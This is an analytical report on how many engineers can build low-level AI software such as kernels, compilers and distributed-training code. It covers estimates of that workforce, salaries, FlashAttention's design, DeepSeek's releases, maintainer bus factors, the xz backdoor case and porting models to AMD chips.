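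A specification written in good faith can also leave out something that matters. Triton's compiler used to replace a multiplication followed by an addition with one fused instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088, which is exact.

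Barber recounts that OpenAI removed the automatic replacement and inserted the fused instruction by hand in the kernels that had relied on the replacement. But it could do this only for its own kernels. When an OpenAI engineer mentioned at a Triton conference that the change was already in the public version, people in the audience began hurriedly searching their code. They could not have specified the right behaviour without knowing that there was a choice to make.

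### The group was always small

The remaining argument is that the group is small but always has been. No writer cited here makes it in full, though its parts are familiar. Shan and colleagues say that MoRI, AMD's software for moving data between accelerators, depends on five or six engineers, yet they still call it "a real win". If small teams have always built this software, a shortage of experts is normal.

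Outsiders could never have rebuilt the stack on their own. Sul and Ré write that a codebase depends on conventions "only the team that wrote it really understands", and this was already true when people wrote every line. A regulator or university that could not have replaced a company's stack in 2020 is no worse off when agents write the next version.

Another part of the argument is that faults at this level mostly reduce speed or lose money, which is close to Pistillo and colleagues' view of kernel work. A slow kernel wastes chip time, and a crash stops the job, so somebody notices. Together, these points contradict the fifth premise. On this view, outsiders were never able to audit or rebuild the stack, and companies can treat its faults as ordinary engineering costs.

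The points about size and outsiders are largely true, but they aren't enough to reject the safety argument, which is about a small group that stops training successors. On that argument, someone must be able to rebuild the stack, though it doesn't have to be a regulator. Until now, the people inside the companies could do it.

The harm from a fault is limited to lost speed or money only if someone notices it. Shan and colleagues describe one that was easy to miss, in AMD's software for running DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, across several machines. With few requests in progress, the model produced fluent but wrong text and scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. This happened because a kernel added up results in memory that had not been cleared. AMD fixed the fault in June 2026.

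Shan and colleagues wrote in July that a milder fault remained. With 64 requests in progress at once, the model scored about 80%, compared with about 94% at every other load they tested, so it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A developer who evaluated the model only at the other loads would have missed the fault. AMD attributed the drop to numerical corner cases that only this batch size triggers, and declined to prioritize a fix.

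## How many people can do this work, and who employs them

No census of experts in low-level AI software exists. Research papers on AI-written kernels often mention a shortage without quantifying it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes "a small group of highly specialized experts", and *Kevin* (2025), which is about training another kernel-writing model, refers to "a limited number of developers". Researchers in this field have a reason to stress scarcity, since it makes an automatic kernel writer worth building. *Kevin* does give one concrete sign of scarcity, which is that an efficient version of FlashAttention for the H100's generation of chips arrived two years after the chips did. Either a shortage of experts or the difficulty of the problem would explain the delay.

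At the other extreme, Nvidia (2026) counts over 7.5 million developers in its annual report who use CUDA "and our other software tools". The figure doesn't separate people who write kernels from people who call finished ones, so it doesn't show how many could write them.

### Contributors and contestants

Open-source projects keep a public record of who has changed their code. A dataset on the Hugging Face website, *PyTorchConference2025 GithubRepos*, gives yearly numbers of contributors for about a hundred projects. Eight of them are kernel libraries: CUTLASS, FlashInfer, Liger-Kernel, ThunderKittens, QuACK and AMD's AITER, Composable Kernel and hipBLASLt. Six are compilers or kernel languages for AI: Triton, Triton-distributed, TileLang, Helion, Lightning Thunder and Modular's platform. Four concern training or communication across many accelerators: torchtitan, DeepSpeed, Monarch and NCCL.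 Adding up the contributors gives these totals:

| Kind of work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernels | 145 | 326 | 730 |
| Compilers and kernel languages | 287 | 459 | 667 |
| Large-scale training | 172 | 182 | 307 |

Which projects to count is a matter of judgement. LLVM, a general compiler toolkit, would add 2,378 people in 2025, but most of its code has nothing to do with AI chips.

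The growth looks faster than it was. The dataset covers projects that mattered in 2025, so projects that have faded since 2023 may be missing, and several of those above hardly existed in 2023. Some newcomers had only moved from one project to another. Still, Triton existed throughout, and its contributors rose from 159 to 233. The number of people doing this work in public was probably growing in the years up to 2025, before agents became good at writing kernels.

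These totals include people who are not experts, because someone who corrected a comment counts as much as the person who designed the library. They also leave out everyone who works on closed code. AMD's three libraries account for 354 of the 730 kernel contributors, but this overstates AMD's share of the world's kernel writers, because AMD develops those libraries in public while Nvidia keeps cuBLAS closed. Nvidia's NCCL has a public repository, but the dataset shows only seven contributors to it in 2025, and Nvidia presumably has more people working on it internally.

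Kernel contests provide another count. GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers, ran one in 2025, and AMD put up $100,000. GPU MODE's *News and Announcements* (2025) reports that at least 163 teams made over 30,000 submissions and that the best kernels were faster than AMD's own. Teams could have up to three members, so 163 teams means between 163 and 489 people. Anyone in the world could enter and use AMD's chips for free. Some entrants were surely learners, and many experts will have lacked the time or their employer's permission to enter.

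By 2026 a high place in such a contest no longer showed that the entrant could write a kernel. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, examined a GPU MODE contest held that summer in QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones. The entrants who came fifth and twelfth (out of 183, according to the latter) had both used coding agents, and both said they were new to QR, though not necessarily to kernels. When Fountoulakis and colleagues ran 1,050 further test cases from the contest's own generator, the fifth-placed kernel failed 357 and the winning kernel failed 155.

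Contests held before AI agents were common are therefore better evidence of how many people can do this work. GPU MODE has released submissions from several of its contests in the KernelBot dataset. A researcher could use them to count the distinct entrants and see how many entered more than one contest.

### An estimate, step by step

An estimate can start from the 2025 contributor totals, but every percentage applied to them below is an assumption.

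Some people contributed to more than one project, particularly at AMD, so the number of distinct people is perhaps 70% to 90% of the total. Most of them have made small changes to software that others designed. For kernels and training, a plausible assumption is that 20% to 50% could write competitive software from scratch. For compilers, 10% to 30% seems more realistic, because a compiler has many parts and a contributor can work on one for years without learning the rest.

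The last step adds the people who don't appear in these eighteen projects. They work on vendors' closed libraries, on Google's and Amazon's chip teams, at the frontier laboratories, at companies in China, or on other open projects. The assumption is that including them brings the total to between 3 and 15 times the number of visible experts.

| Step | Kernels | Compilers | Large-scale training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
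| Contributors in 2025 | 730 | 667 | 307 |
| Distinct people | 511–657 | 467–600 | 215–276 |
| Able to write it from scratch | 102–329 | 47–180 | 43–138 |
| Including people outside these projects | 310–4,900 | 140–2,700 | 130–2,100 |

Few people do all three kinds of work, so adding the columns should not count many people twice. Employers also treat them as different jobs. In its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Accelerators*, OpenAI says the role involves working on kernels and splitting models across new chips, and is not focused on compilers. The columns add up to between about 600 and just under 10,000 people. Even the high figure is about one in 770 of the developers Nvidia counts.

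The estimate depends most on the multiplier for people outside the open projects. Raising it from 3 to 15 makes the estimate five times as large. Varying the share of people who could write the software from scratch changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5 for kernels and training and 3 for compilers. Varying the correction for double counting changes the estimate by a factor of less than 1.3.

Nvidia's staff numbers narrow the multiplier a little. The company had about 31,000 people in research and development at the end of its fiscal year 2026, and more than half of its engineers work on software. If nearly all of the 31,000 are engineers, at least 15,000 of them work on software. If only 2% of those could write a competitive kernel, Nvidia alone would have about 300 kernel writers, which is the entire low estimate for the world, so the low end is probably too low. The high end would require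 about 4,600 kernel experts outside the open libraries, or ten employers with 460 each. That seems like a lot, though the public record doesn't rule it out. A figure of 1,000 to 3,000 kernel writers is more believable than either end, and the numbers for compilers and training are probably smaller.

The uncertainty about the group's size leaves open how quickly it could shrink, which matters for the safety argument. A few companies' hiring decisions could halve a group of 600, but they could hardly halve a group of 10,000.

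### Employers and countries

No public figures divide low-level experts by employer. Nvidia probably employs the most, given how much of the stack it writes and how many software engineers it has, but it doesn't publish the size of the teams behind cuBLAS, NCCL or its compilers. The public counts aren't detailed enough to rank Google, AMD, Amazon and the frontier laboratories either. It is plausible that a few employers have most of these people, but the available data can't confirm it.

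More companies need these experts now than when most AI ran on Nvidia's chips alone. In its annual report, Nvidia names eight large companies that compete with it in accelerators or are designing their own accelerated-computing hardware: AMD, Intel, Huawei, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Baidu. OpenAI is also designing chips. Each new chip needs kernels and usually a compiler, and an expert who has spent years on one company's hardware can't immediately do the same work on another's. Having more employers makes the experts less dependent on any one company, but it also spreads them across more kinds of chip.

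Nvidia's turnover across all staff was only 3.7% in fiscal 2026, a very good year for the company. If its kernel writers left at that rate and Nvidia replaced none of them, their number would take about 18 years to halve. The profession would shrink more slowly, because some of those who left would go on writing kernels for a competitor. Expertise could be lost much faster, without any change in staff counts, if experts kept their jobs but stopped writing low-level code, much as Bainbridge's operators stopped controlling their plants by hand.

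Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, three of the eight companies on Nvidia's list, are Chinese. ByteDance, also Chinese, publishes Triton-distributed, one of the compiler projects counted above. Nvidia says that US export controls had in effect shut it out of China's data-centre market by the end of fiscal 2026, and that this helped its competitors build larger developer communities. China therefore has its own low-level experts, though their number is unknown, and its work on domestic chips gives it a reason to train more.

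American laboratories can't simply hire from that group when they run short. OpenAI warns candidates for its accelerator job that they may have to meet legal-status requirements under export control law. Location also limits the choice. Anthropic advertises its GPU job in San Francisco, New York and Seattle, and OpenAI's similar jobs are in San Francisco, one of them with the option of Seattle. Nvidia, by comparison, has staff in 38 countries. A given laboratory could therefore hire fewer people quickly than the world total of a few thousand experts suggests.

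### Pay and hiring as agents improved

The laboratories publish salary ranges in their job advertisements. These are the ranges in advertisements that were open in 2026, before equity:

- Anthropic's *Performance Engineer, GPU* (2025), which the company updated in August 2026: $280,000–850,000.
- A more general performance engineering job at Anthropic, in January: $350,000–850,000.
- Anthropic's *TPU Kernel Engineer* (2026), in February: $280,000–560,000.
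- OpenAI's *Workload Porting & Performance Engineer* (2026), in April: $342,000–555,000.
- OpenAI's *Training Performance Engineer*, for finding and removing delays in large training runs: $295,000–500,000.
- OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Kernel Performance & AI Tooling*: $266,000–445,000.
- The accelerator job at OpenAI: $295,000–380,000.

Salaries like these are consistent with a shortage but don't prove one, because frontier laboratories pay many kinds of engineer very well. Only a comparison with pay for their other jobs would show how much of the salary is for low-level skill.

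In September 2025 Anthropic offered $315,000–560,000 for its GPU job. By August 2026 the top of the range was 52% higher and the bottom 11% lower. If AI agents had made these engineers easy to replace, the company would have had little reason to raise the top. The bottom may have fallen because Anthropic had become willing to hire less experienced people, or because it had merged several grades into one advertisement.

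The laboratories also kept advertising for experts. Anthropic published a new advertisement, *Performance Engineer, Inference Systems* (2026), in May 2026, when Claude already wrote most of the company's code, by Anthropic's account. OpenAI was still advertising its accelerator job in November, four months after Tillet's remark about agents taking over jobs. AMD's prize money for GPU MODE contests also grew, from $100,000 in 2025 to $1.1 million in AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026). But AMD may have been paying for publicity and faster code as much as for contact with engineers, and neither laboratory reveals how many people it hires through each advertisement. The evidence suggests that demand for experts had not collapsed by late 2026, but it can't rule out a gradual fall.

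Some of the work did change. In September 2025 OpenAI was looking for an engineer for its Kernel Libraries team, which wrote compute and communication kernels for the company's research clusters. In June 2026 it was advertising another job, *Kernel Performance & AI Tooling*, in which an engineer sets up optimisation problems for AI systems, runs the searches, debugs the resulting code and puts the improvements into production. The two jobs are in different parts of the company, so the newer one did not necessarily replace the older. OpenAI expects engineers in the newer job to write less of the code themselves, but it still wants "real depth in kernels and accelerators" and enough knowledge to find out why a generated kernel is wrong.

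People with that depth of expertise mostly gained it by writing kernels by hand. For the accelerator job, OpenAI looks for at least three years of work on AI infrastructure and hands-on experience with chips at data-centre scale. Hiring such a person moves an expert from one employer to another without increasing the number of experts.

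## How much depends on small teams and a few maintainers

A few of these experts write code that thousands of others run, so a head count understates how much depends on them. FlashAttention is the best-known example. Tri Dao has written or co-written all four versions of this attention kernel since 2022. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released another widely used set of tools over one week in February 2025.

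### How FlashAttention avoids a very large table

For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), attention starts from three tables, Q, K and V. Each has one row per token, often 128 numbers long. To process a token, the model compares that token's row of Q with every row of K, which gives N scores. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The output for the token is the weighted average of the rows of V. A model does this many times in parallel in every layer, and each parallel copy is called a "head".

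The scores for N tokens form an N × N table. At 8,192 tokens that is 67 million entries, or 134 MB per head in 16-bit numbers, while Q, K and V take about 2 MB each. An ordinary implementation uses separate kernels for the scores, the softmax and the final averaging. It writes the table of scores to main memory, reads it back, writes a table of weights of the same size and reads that back. This adds up to 537 MB of traffic, which takes an H100 about 0.16 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.035 milliseconds.

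FlashAttention never writes the large table to main memory. It holds a tile of Q on the chip, goes through K and V tile by tile, and does all three steps in a single kernel. This is difficult because softmax divides by a total over the whole row, so it seems to need every score before it can produce any weight. Implementations also first subtract the row's largest score from every score, because *e*^89 is too large for an ordinary 32-bit number.

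The kernel gets around this by keeping three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted sum of rows of V so far (O). When a new tile brings scores s and rows v, it updates them as follows:

m_new = max(m, largest s in the tile)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + sum of e^(s − m_new)

O_new = e^(m − m_new) × O + sum of e^(s − m_new) × v

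After the last tile, it divides O by ℓ. The factor e^(m − m_new) shrinks the old totals whenever a larger score appears, so the old and new terms are on the same scale.

Suppose each tile holds one score, and each row of V is a single number. The first score is 1 with value 10, so m = 1, ℓ = 1 and O = 10. The second score is 3 with value 20. The correction factor is e^(−2), or 0.135, so ℓ becomes 1.135 and O becomes 21.35. Dividing O by ℓ gives 18.8, the same result as an ordinary softmax over both scores.

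In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) use tiling and, for training, recompute the scores during the backward pass instead of storing them. They describe both techniques as well established. Their contribution was to combine the two in one CUDA kernel. They point out that PyTorch and similar Python tools did not give researchers the control over memory that this required. Someone who knew the mathematics but could not write CUDA would have been unable to implement the method.

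Their results are now dated, since they compared the kernel with the software of 2022. On an A100, the forward and backward passes of attention for a medium-sized GPT-2 model together took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The kernel did about 13% more arithmetic because of the recomputation, but it cut main-memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. Training the small GPT-2 on eight A100s took 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 using Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 9.5 using Hugging Face's code. Memory use grew in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, and was up to 20 times lower than with other exact methods, which made much longer texts practical.

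### Four versions and thirteen authors

| Version | Year | Authors | Nvidia GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 5 | A100 |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | 1 | A100 |
| FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | 6 | H100 |
| FlashAttention-4 | 2026 | 6 | B200 |

Thirteen different people wrote these papers. Dao is the only one on all four, and Jay Shah and Vijay Thakkar are on the last two. The author lists leave out some people who helped. Dao and colleagues started from attention code in Apex, an Nvidia library, and they thank Young-Jun Ko for explaining his implementation in depth and answering their questions about CUDA. They had his source code and still needed him to explain it, which is slight evidence that some of this knowledge is tacit.

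A kernel written for one generation of chips may not run on the next. PyTorch's *FlexAttention FlashAttention 4 fast and flexible* explains that FlashAttention-3 does not run on Blackwell because the chips lack the H100's `wgmma` instruction. To get fast attention on Blackwell for FlexAttention, a tool for defining new variants of attention, PyTorch's developers built on Dao's next version of FlashAttention. In the meantime, users could turn to Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, which supported attention on the new chips early.

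Changing the instructions was not enough, because the new chip also has a different bottleneck. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FlashAttention-4* that the tensor cores of a B200 need 1,024 clock cycles to process a 128 × 128 tile of scores when each row is 128 numbers long, and that the unit that computes exponentials needs just as many. Nvidia had doubled the tensor cores' speed per cycle since the H100 but left the exponential unit as it was. On an H100, the tensor cores would take 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could easily be computed in the meantime.

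FlashAttention-4 therefore computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on units that normally do multiplication and addition. The polynomial is roughly 600 times less accurate than the hardware, but rounding the result to 16 bits introduces a much larger error anyway. The kernel also skips the correction factor in the formula above until the scores have risen enough for the correction to matter, by default a factor of 256. This is safe because ℓ and O stay on the same scale, and the final division cancels that scale.

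Zadouri and colleagues measured their kernel at up to 1,613 teraflops on a B200, or 71% of the chip's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of Nvidia's cuDNN library and up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel. They then worked with the cuDNN team to add some of the techniques to the library, and newer versions reach similar speeds.

Version 4 of FlashAttention was still unfinished in autumn 2026. Its package page, *Flash Attention 4* (Guessous, 2026), lists beta releases nearly every week, ending with beta 32 on September 23. The main package was still on version 2, with a release in June, according to Dao's *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1* (2026).

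The small number of authors doesn't prove that nobody else could have done this. By September 2026 Shah and two engineers at Meta had written a competing kernel in an extension of Triton. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports that it was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 test cases, but 1.5% slower in the forward pass of causal attention, the form that language models use to generate text. The kernel mostly subtracts a fixed amount instead of the running maximum, so the old totals need no correcting. The two Meta engineers were new to the FlashAttention series, but Shah had co-written versions 3 and 4, so the team was only partly independent.

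Another extension, to 4-bit numbers, has a single author. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) states that AI tools helped with the code and that the author reviewed their output. Someone working alone can apparently get further than before, at least when starting from a kernel that experts have published.

If Dao had stopped work in 2024, Nvidia would presumably still have produced fast attention for Blackwell, since it sells the chips and already had a kernel. Progress would probably have been slower, and more of the work would have stayed in a closed library. AI developers therefore do depend on FlashAttention's authors, but only to a limited extent, and mostly in the months after a new chip comes out.

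### What DeepSeek released in February 2025

On February 21, 2025, DeepSeek announced that it would publish five code repositories over the following week. It called itself a "small team", according to TechNode's *DeepSeek announces open source initiative and revealed FlashMLA model* (2025). It released more than five pieces of software, mostly low-level tools that it used for its own large mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek's *open infra index* and a copy of the company's text in the forum thread *Deepseek* describe the releases.

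- **FlashMLA** is an attention kernel for H100-generation chips. It handles the stage in which a model generates text token by token, and it serves DeepSeek's own form of attention, which stores earlier text in compressed form. Requests of different lengths can run together. DeepSeek reports 580 teraflops when arithmetic is the limit, and 3,000 GB a second when memory is, on an H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.
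- **DeepEP** moves data for expert parallelism, both inside a machine and between machines. It has one set of kernels for moving large volumes, which suits training, and another for short delays, which suits generating text.
- **DeepGEMM** multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers, both for ordinary layers and for experts. The core is about 300 lines long. DeepSeek says it reaches more than 1,350 teraflops and beats expert-tuned kernels at most matrix sizes.
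- **DualPipe** is a schedule for pipeline parallelism. It feeds work into the pipeline from both ends, so that accelerators can compute on one batch while they exchange data for another.
- **EPLB** balances the load between experts. Some experts receive far more text than others, and without balancing, the accelerators that hold them would keep the rest waiting.

DeepSeek also published a file system, 3FS. The company measured the speeds itself, but anyone with the same chips can repeat the measurements, whereas outsiders can't check most companies' claims about internal software this way.

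The announcements credit the company, not individuals, but DualPipe's repository credits three people, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Outside DeepSeek, the developers of vLLM and SGLang, two of the main open-source programs for serving language models, added support for DeepEP and DeepGEMM. Many companies could then serve large mixture-of-experts models without employing anyone who could write this kind of communication code.

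Publishing the code also created work for DeepSeek. In early 2026 DeepEP had 170 open issues (reports of problems or requests) and 59 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision), according to a copy of DeepSeek's code page. FlashMLA had 64 issues and 31 pull requests. The company still maintains the software. Good First Issue's *deepseek-ai repositories* shows changes to DeepEP in late May 2026 and to DeepGEMM on June 1, more than a year after their release. But DeepSeek has no obligation to maintain the code for its competitors. If it stopped, another company could legally copy the code and continue developing it, provided that company had people who understood the code.

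### Counting the people a project depends on

Software engineers describe this kind of dependence with a project's bus factor, or truck factor, which is the number of people who would have to be hit by a bus, or just quit, before the project was in serious trouble. A common measure is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of the files without an active author. Suppose a project has ten files, and Ana is the only author of four, Ben of three and Chloe of the other three. Losing Ana leaves four files without an author, and losing Ben as well leaves seven, so the bus factor is 2.

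Truck factor estimates are better at identifying a project's main developers than at predicting what would happen without them. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) covers 133 GitHub projects, and the researchers asked developers whether the estimates were right. Developers of 67 projects answered. In 84% of valid answers, they agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors, but only 53% were positive about the estimated truck factor itself.

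*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler measure for AI software: the smallest number of people who together made half of all commits (recorded changes to the code). Its data end in September 2022. For later years, the statistics site Ecosyste.ms publishes the number of commits and the share made by the most active person. The figures below on Triton and on TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models, come from the site's pages *pytorch-triton*, *GitHub / openai / triton issue stats* and *GitHub / NVIDIA/TensorRT-LLM committers*, which have no exact dates.

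| Project | What the count covers | How concentrated it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TensorFlow | Commits to September 2022 | 78 people made half |
| PyTorch | Commits to September 2022 | 43 people made half |
| Transformers | Commits to September 2022 | 5 people made half |
| Triton | 2,415 commits by 330 people | The top person made about 20% |
| Triton | About 1,970 pull requests | The top four people made about 25% |
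| TensorRT-LLM | About 120 commits by 19 people | The top person made about 66% |

PyTorch and TensorFlow look safe by this measure, although a count for a whole framework can hide one part, such as the compiler, that only a few people know. Triton is somewhere in between. Its creator, Philippe Tillet, had opened 112 of the pull requests, and two other people had each opened more. Judging by the counts for the most active contributors, it would take at least 20 people to account for half of all pull requests. An older snapshot, on Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / triton-lang / triton*, lists 125 authors, and the most active one made about 37% of commits. So the project came to depend less on one person as it grew.

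The TensorRT-LLM figure is probably misleading. Nvidia develops much of its software internally, and companies that work this way often publish their code in large batches through one employee's account. That person would then get the credit for a whole team's work. The same problem affects NCCL, which had seven public contributors in 2025. Nobody outside Nvidia can work out a bus factor for NCCL, cuBLAS or `ptxas`, even though nearly everyone who trains models on Nvidia's chips relies on them.

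Automated counts can also overstate the number of maintainers. The Linux Foundation's *vLLM* page lists 952 "active maintainers" with the right to merge changes. That number is more likely a count of people who contributed in some way, since a project that let nearly a thousand people merge changes would have very little control over its code.

AI agents make all these measures less reliable. When a person submits a file that an agent wrote, the record lists the person as its author. If that person never studied the file, none of its listed authors understands it, and the calculated bus factor is too high. A library could appear to have enough authors for years while the number of people able to repair it fell.

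### A heavier load and new owners

FlashAttention shows that widely used software can depend on a few maintainers. Ecosyste.ms' *flash-attn* at one point recorded 763,017 downloads in a month, by people and automated systems, and 317 public repositories that depended on the package. DepScope's *flash_attn* later put downloads at about 523,000 a week and listed one maintainer on PyPI, the site that distributes Python packages. More than one person may write the code, but one account can publish new versions, and whoever controls that account controls what all those users install.

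The package's users also regularly send its maintainers questions and code. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Dao-AILab / flash-attention issue stats* counts 472 issues and 121 pull requests in a single year, or about nine issues and two pull requests a week. The maintainers merged 68 pull requests that year. Even a small pull request can be hard to review, because changing ten lines of an attention kernel can alter how threads wait for each other, and a reviewer may need to test the change on several kinds of GPU.

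Those counts are undated and don't separate code by people from code by agents. The best evidence on agents is still Bodkin and colleagues' finding that output rose and review became thinner across open-source AI projects. If kernel libraries are following the same pattern, their maintainers are either spending much more time on review or checking each change less closely. Agents make it easy for people to propose changes to code they don't understand, which leaves maintainers with the work of understanding it. Agents can also help maintainers by reproducing reported bugs or running tests before a person looks at them. It isn't known whether maintainers have gained or lost time overall.

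People also leave, and companies change hands. Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, left Meta in November 2025. PyTorch was well placed to cope because dozens of people already shared most of the work in 2022. Meta also handed the project to the Linux Foundation that year, so no single company owned it.

Hugging Face's Transformers, a library of model definitions that sits above the kernels, was in a weaker position in 2022, when five people made half its commits. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a deal that would give the library a new owner. Osborne and colleagues found that when one company hosts an open-source project, it alone makes the final decisions, and outside contributors worry that it might change the licence. Nvidia is also the largest seller of accelerators, and Transformers is one of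 the libraries that AMD, Google and others need their chips to run well. Nvidia could keep its promise and still give its own hardware priority through the work it assigns to the maintainers it employs.

### The xz backdoor

A tired maintainer can be a security problem as well as a bottleneck. The best-known example is XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone and without pay. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Collin, who had mentioned problems with his mental health, gradually gave Tan control over releases. In February 2024 Tan published a version with a backdoor, which would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

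Someone could try the same thing in many parts of AI software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) traces a sample stack of 48 open-source projects and finds that they use 4,664 other packages directly and another 11,508 indirectly. Attackers have already targeted this kind of software. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) lists LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to language models, alongside XZ Utils as a target of supply-chain attacks.

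FlashAttention's developers are less exposed than Collin was, because universities and companies employ them and they know many of their collaborators personally. The sole, unpaid maintainer of a small kernel library would be closer to Collin's position, and might welcome a stranger who sent fast, well-tested kernels every week. With coding agents, that stranger would no longer need years of practice to look like an expert.

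Tan had hidden part of the backdoor in files that looked like test data, so reading the ordinary source code would not have revealed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in maintaining xz, found it in March 2024 because he was measuring the performance of a database and noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long.

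## Scarce engineers and the choice of chips beyond Nvidia

To move a model from Nvidia's chips to another vendor's, a company has to do a bring-up, the work of getting the model to run correctly and fast on the new chip. Until recently this took a large team of low-level experts, so which chips a company could buy depended partly on the supply of such people. AMD is the best-documented case. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta began training its recommendation models, which rank posts and adverts, on AMD's MI350X as well as Nvidia's B200.

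### What a bring-up consists of

The work starts with the kernels. AMD's counterpart to CUDA is HIP, and AMD's tools translate most CUDA code into it automatically. The translated code usually runs but still contains assumptions about Nvidia's chips. For example, Nvidia's hardware runs threads in groups of 32, while the MI350X uses groups of 64, so a kernel hard-coded for groups of 32 may waste part of the chip. If Nvidia has a library that AMD lacks, someone also has to write a substitute.

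Engineers have to redesign the fastest kernels for AMD's chips, not just translate them. The H100 kernel described earlier divided its threads into producers and consumers and gave the consumers extra registers. AMD's chips of this generation can't reassign registers. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of building blocks for AMD kernels, found that the producer-consumer design performs poorly on these chips.

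In slides for MLSys 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the speed of their matrix kernel on AMD's MI355X, a higher-power version of the MI350X. With four groups of producers and eight of consumers, the kernel used 128 × 256 tiles and reached 893 teraflops. Without producers, it could use 256 × 256 tiles and reached 1,605 teraflops, slightly more than the 1,570 of an Nvidia kernel on a B200. The two designs were almost equally fast when both used 192 × 256 tiles, so the gain came from the larger tile. An engineer who knew only Nvidia's chips would probably have started with the slower design.

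Once the code runs, the engineers compare its numbers with those from the old chip. The results rarely match exactly, because the chips may add numbers in a different order or support different formats, and someone has to decide which differences are harmless. Some of Meta's models use TF32, a number format the MI350X lacks. AMD's software replaces each TF32 multiplication with three 16-bit ones. The usual method splits each number into a coarse part and a small correction. In decimal, 3.14 × 2.72 becomes 3.1 × 2.7 + 3.1 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 2.7, which gives 8.54 instead of the exact 8.5408. Meta trained tens of models on both vendors' chips, and the training loss (the model's error) differed by no more than 0.3%.

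The software that passes data between chips needs similar attention. AMD's library, RCCL, was initially half as fast as Nvidia's NCCL on Meta's machines. One of RCCL's protocols wrote data in units of 128 bytes, but AMD's chips handle memory in lines of 64 bytes, so every unit straddled two lines. The engineers switched to packets with 56 bytes of data and an 8-byte flag, so that each packet fits in one line and arrives whole. This doubled the speed of two common exchanges, and other changes helped bring RCCL within 10–15% of NCCL's speed.

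Engineers then tune the code for the chip. The MI350X contains eight smaller chips, or chiplets, each with 32 cores and its own L2 cache. In a tiled matrix multiplication, each tile needs a slice of both matrices at every step, so 32 tiles request 64 slices. If the tiles form a block of 4 by 8, they need 12 different slices, and the cache can serve the other 52 requests, or 81%. If they form a single row, they need 33 different slices, and the cache can serve only 48% of requests.

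Engineers used to find good settings by trying many and storing the best in a table. Each of Meta's models contains thousands of matrix shapes, too many to test this way. Zhang and colleagues' tool, Origami, does calculations like the one above in microseconds. The settings it chose ran, on average, at 93% of the speed of those found by exhaustive testing.

The chiplets also make some ordinary Nvidia code very slow. When thousands of threads add to one shared counter, the chiplets have to coordinate every change, and the MI350X can take over ten times as long as the B200. In one kernel, the engineers had each block of 1,024 threads add up its own counts first and send a single total. In a typical case this cut the time from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds.

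Some faults appear only when many chips run together for a long time. Meta encountered memory faults and silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Its engineers built a check that repeats a step, compares the results and finds the GPU whose result differs from those of all the others in its machine. They report that the check caught more than twice as much corruption as the vendor's tool.

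### Why the shortage favoured Nvidia

The MI355X's specifications are at least as good as the B200's. Its peak for 16-bit matrix arithmetic is 2.5 petaflops against 2.2, its memory is equally fast, and it holds 288 GB instead of 180. Yet in November 2025 Hu and colleagues found that two widely available kernels for the backward pass of attention ran much slower on the MI355X than the best one. The kernel in AITER, AMD's own library, reached 30% of the best kernel's speed, and PyTorch's reached 24%.

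Slow kernels can cancel an advantage in peak speed. Suppose backward attention takes 20% of a training step with the best kernel. The whole training step would take 47% longer with AITER's kernel and 63% longer with PyTorch's, while AMD's advantage in peak arithmetic is 14%.

Experts wrote AMD's fastest kernels in assembly, one operation at a time, for a chip with some undocumented behaviour. There were too few of these experts to cover everything customers wanted to run. Hu and colleagues wrote a forward attention kernel in about 500 lines of code that beat AMD's assembly on average, showing that the chip could run faster than AMD's kernels had allowed. They measured their own work, but their later slides list AMD's AITER library among the projects that have adopted it.

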